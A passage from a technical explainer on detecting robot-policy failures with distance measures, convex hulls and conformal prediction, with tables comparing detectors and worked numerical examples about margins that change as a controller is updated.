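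| Drawer | 96% (7%) | 96% (7%) | 61% (12%) | 69% (33%) |
| Kitchen | 100% (7%) | 100% (14%) | 1% (5%) | 89% (12%) |
| Stack T | 87% (0%) | 89% (0%) | 53% (0%) | 66% (0%) |
| Mixer | 89% (17%) | 92% (17%) | 24% (0%) | 33% (0%) |

Feature distance detected every failure of one policy in the kitchen task and almost none of the other's. Part of the reason is that the threshold was set from only 20 successful runs. With a target of 5% false alarms, the usual conformal formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual successful run can raise it too high for failures to trigger the alarm. Some of the false-alarm rates are also very uncertain. X-VLA failed so often at Stack T that its 0% false-alarm rate there was calculated from about one successful run.

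Even a perfect measure of proximity to the training data would not detect failures perfectly, because a robot can complete a task from an unfamiliar state or fail in one close to the data. Seligmann and colleagues note that their method can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither its features nor its plans look unusual.

Podolinsky and colleagues compared several detectors on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Their distance detectors use the distance to steps from successful runs minus the distance to steps from failed runs, so they do not test proximity alone. The table also includes VLA-TuG, a small network trained to recognise the steps leading up to a failure. Scores in the table are the share of failures detected by the time the failure began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm that went off at random at the start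 of runs would score 20%.

| | Simulation, familiar skills | Simulation, new skills | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71% | 16% | 43% | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69% | 19% | 45% | 8% |
| VLA-TuG | 68% | 39% | 48% | 26% |

On new skills and tasks, the distance detectors did no better than random alarms. When everything is unfamiliar, distance no longer separates the runs that will fail from those that will succeed. VLA-TuG did better but still missed most of the failures.

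VLA-TuG's false-alarm rate also missed its target on unfamiliar tasks. In simulation, Podolinsky and colleagues used a common conformal method to set the alarm threshold for 20% false alarms. The rate was 19% on familiar tasks and 37% on unfamiliar ones. They had set the threshold using familiar tasks, so the alarm itself relied on a proximity assumption.

They also used a stricter method that limits false alarms and missed failures together. It gives no threshold if the calibration data cannot support both limits. With the same 20% target, it gave a threshold in only half of the experiments. In those, the false-alarm rate averaged 10% on familiar tasks and 16% on unfamiliar ones.

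The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. On familiar tasks, the detector with the stricter method caught 58% of failures early and raised false alarms in 10% of successful runs. About 90% of its alarms were correct, but more than half of the simulated runs failed. If a robot with the same detector failed in only 2% of runs, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

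### Units and scaling

All these tests depend on how the engineer measures distance. Suppose the drone's current state differs from recorded state A by 1 metre in altitude and from recorded state B by 2 metres per second in speed. In these units, A is closer. If the engineer records altitude in centimetres instead, A is 100 units away and B is still 2, so B becomes the nearest neighbour even though the drone's state hasn't changed.

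A common remedy is to divide each quantity by its standard deviation in the data. If the standard deviation is 5 metres for altitude and 0.5 metres per second for speed, A is 0.2 standard deviations away and B is 4. The alarm in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* also reports these scaled deviations separately for each joint, so an operator can see which joint is in an unusual position.

The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for quantities that vary together. Suppose two joint angles each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. A state where both are 1.5 above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although both states are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

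A state can be rare in the training data without being risky. For the drone model that omits only air drag, the error depends on speed but not altitude, yet an alarm based on standard deviations would still react to an unusual altitude. It would be better to weight each difference by how fast the model's error can change in that direction, which is 0.0094 for speed and zero for altitude. A threshold on distance therefore limits the error only when combined with a Lipschitz constant that uses the same distance.

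### Images and the convex hull

There is no obvious scaling for images. A slight turn of the camera changes almost every pixel but hardly matters for the task, while a thin cable across the robot's path may cause a crash even though it changes only a few pixels.

Internal features can be insensitive to dangerous changes in the pixels as well as harmless ones. If the cable doesn't change the features, the measured distance is zero and the policy acts as if the cable weren't there. Small technical choices also affect how well an alarm works. When Seligmann and colleagues used a single mean and covariance for all the actions in a chunk instead of separate ones, the average precision of their alarm for X-VLA in the kitchen task dropped from 1.00 to 0.67.

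An engineer might try to avoid choosing a distance by checking whether a new point lies inside the *convex hull* of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Rescaling the units doesn't change which points are inside. Many people call predictions inside the hull interpolation and predictions outside it extrapolation, and consider only interpolation safe.

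Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. A simple calculation shows why. To be inside, a point must at least lie between the smallest and largest recorded value of every coordinate. With 9,999 training points, a new point from the same distribution is the most extreme in a given coordinate with probability 2/10,000. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. If they were independent, the chance of being extreme in none of them would be

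(1 − 2/10,000)^150,528 ≈ 10⁻¹³

The calculation is only an illustration, because real pixels are not independent, but the hull is also much smaller than the box it uses. A test based on the hull would reject nearly every new image, including those the network handles well. Balestriero and colleagues therefore question whether hull membership indicates how well a network generalises.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the last hidden layer of typical networks uses only a low-dimensional part of its space, and that most test points lie inside the hull there. But Bonnasse-Gahot also concluded that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion. The error bounds in this field depend on distance to the data, and even in one dimension a point inside the hull can be far from the data. If the drone's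 log contains thrusts from 0 to 5 and from 25 to 30 newtons, 15 newtons is inside the hull but 10 newtons from any data.

### Conformal prediction and a changing controller

Conformal prediction avoids measuring distance in the state space altogether. Suppose an engineer records the model's largest error in each of nine flights:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20

For n flights and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine flights and 80% confidence, k is 8 and the bound is 0.12. If the tenth flight is exchangeable with the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it is at most 0.12 with a probability of at least 80%. For 95% confidence, k would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the engineer would need at least 19 flights.

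Exchangeability fails if the engineer uses the bound to change the controller. A larger bound makes the controller more cautious, so it applies different inputs and reaches different states, where the model errors are different.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A machine has to keep its position x at or above zero. In the model, the machine's velocity equals the input u, but its true velocity is −(1 + x)u, which is in the opposite direction. During calibration, x starts between 0 and 1 and the controller always applies u = −0.3. This makes x rise, so every run is safe, and the model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs.

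The engineer now adds a safety filter based on a barrier function, with 1.34 as the margin for model error. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the filter requires an input of at least 0.84. According to the model, an input this large pushes the machine away from zero, but it actually pushes the machine towards zero. Every run becomes unsafe within two seconds. The larger inputs also increase the model's error, which exceeds 1.34 in every run.

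To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the controller in rounds and add an allowance for each change. Let r be the present margin and q the conformal bound from fresh runs with the present controller. The new margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

The last term bounds how much the new controller can raise the model's largest error in a run. With κ = 0.3, r = 1 and q = 1.2, the smallest valid new margin is 1.286, since 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.286 ≈ 1.286. Using q as the margin would give 1.2, which is too small. If κ is less than 1/3 and each round has enough data, the margin settles close to a fixed value.

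κ also depends on the smoothness assumption. Changing the controller changes the inputs, so the machine's path drifts from the old one. Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller limit this drift, and constants of the dynamics and the model limit how much the error changes along the way. The resulting bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. An engineer can compute constants for the model and the controller, but the true dynamics are unknown. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the combined effect from data, which has all the difficulties described in the previous section. If the true κ in the example were 0.6, the error could reach 1.37, and the margin of 1.286 would be too small.

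They tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using κ = 0.3 and aiming for the error to stay within the margin in at least 90% of runs.

| How the engineer sets the margin | Runs with the error within the margin |
| --- | --- |
| Once, before changing the controller | 66.8% |
| Again in each round, without an allowance | 87.2% |
| Again in each round, with the allowance | 99.8% |

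The experiment shows that the error bound can fail when the controller changes. It does not show that the allowance prevented any collisions, because all three controllers avoided every obstacle. The 99.8% figure suggests that the allowance was larger than necessary.

An engineer who stops changing the controller and its margin can run 300 new, independent trials instead of relying on κ. If the model's error stays within the margin in every trial, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would exceed the margin in less than 1% of runs under the same conditions.
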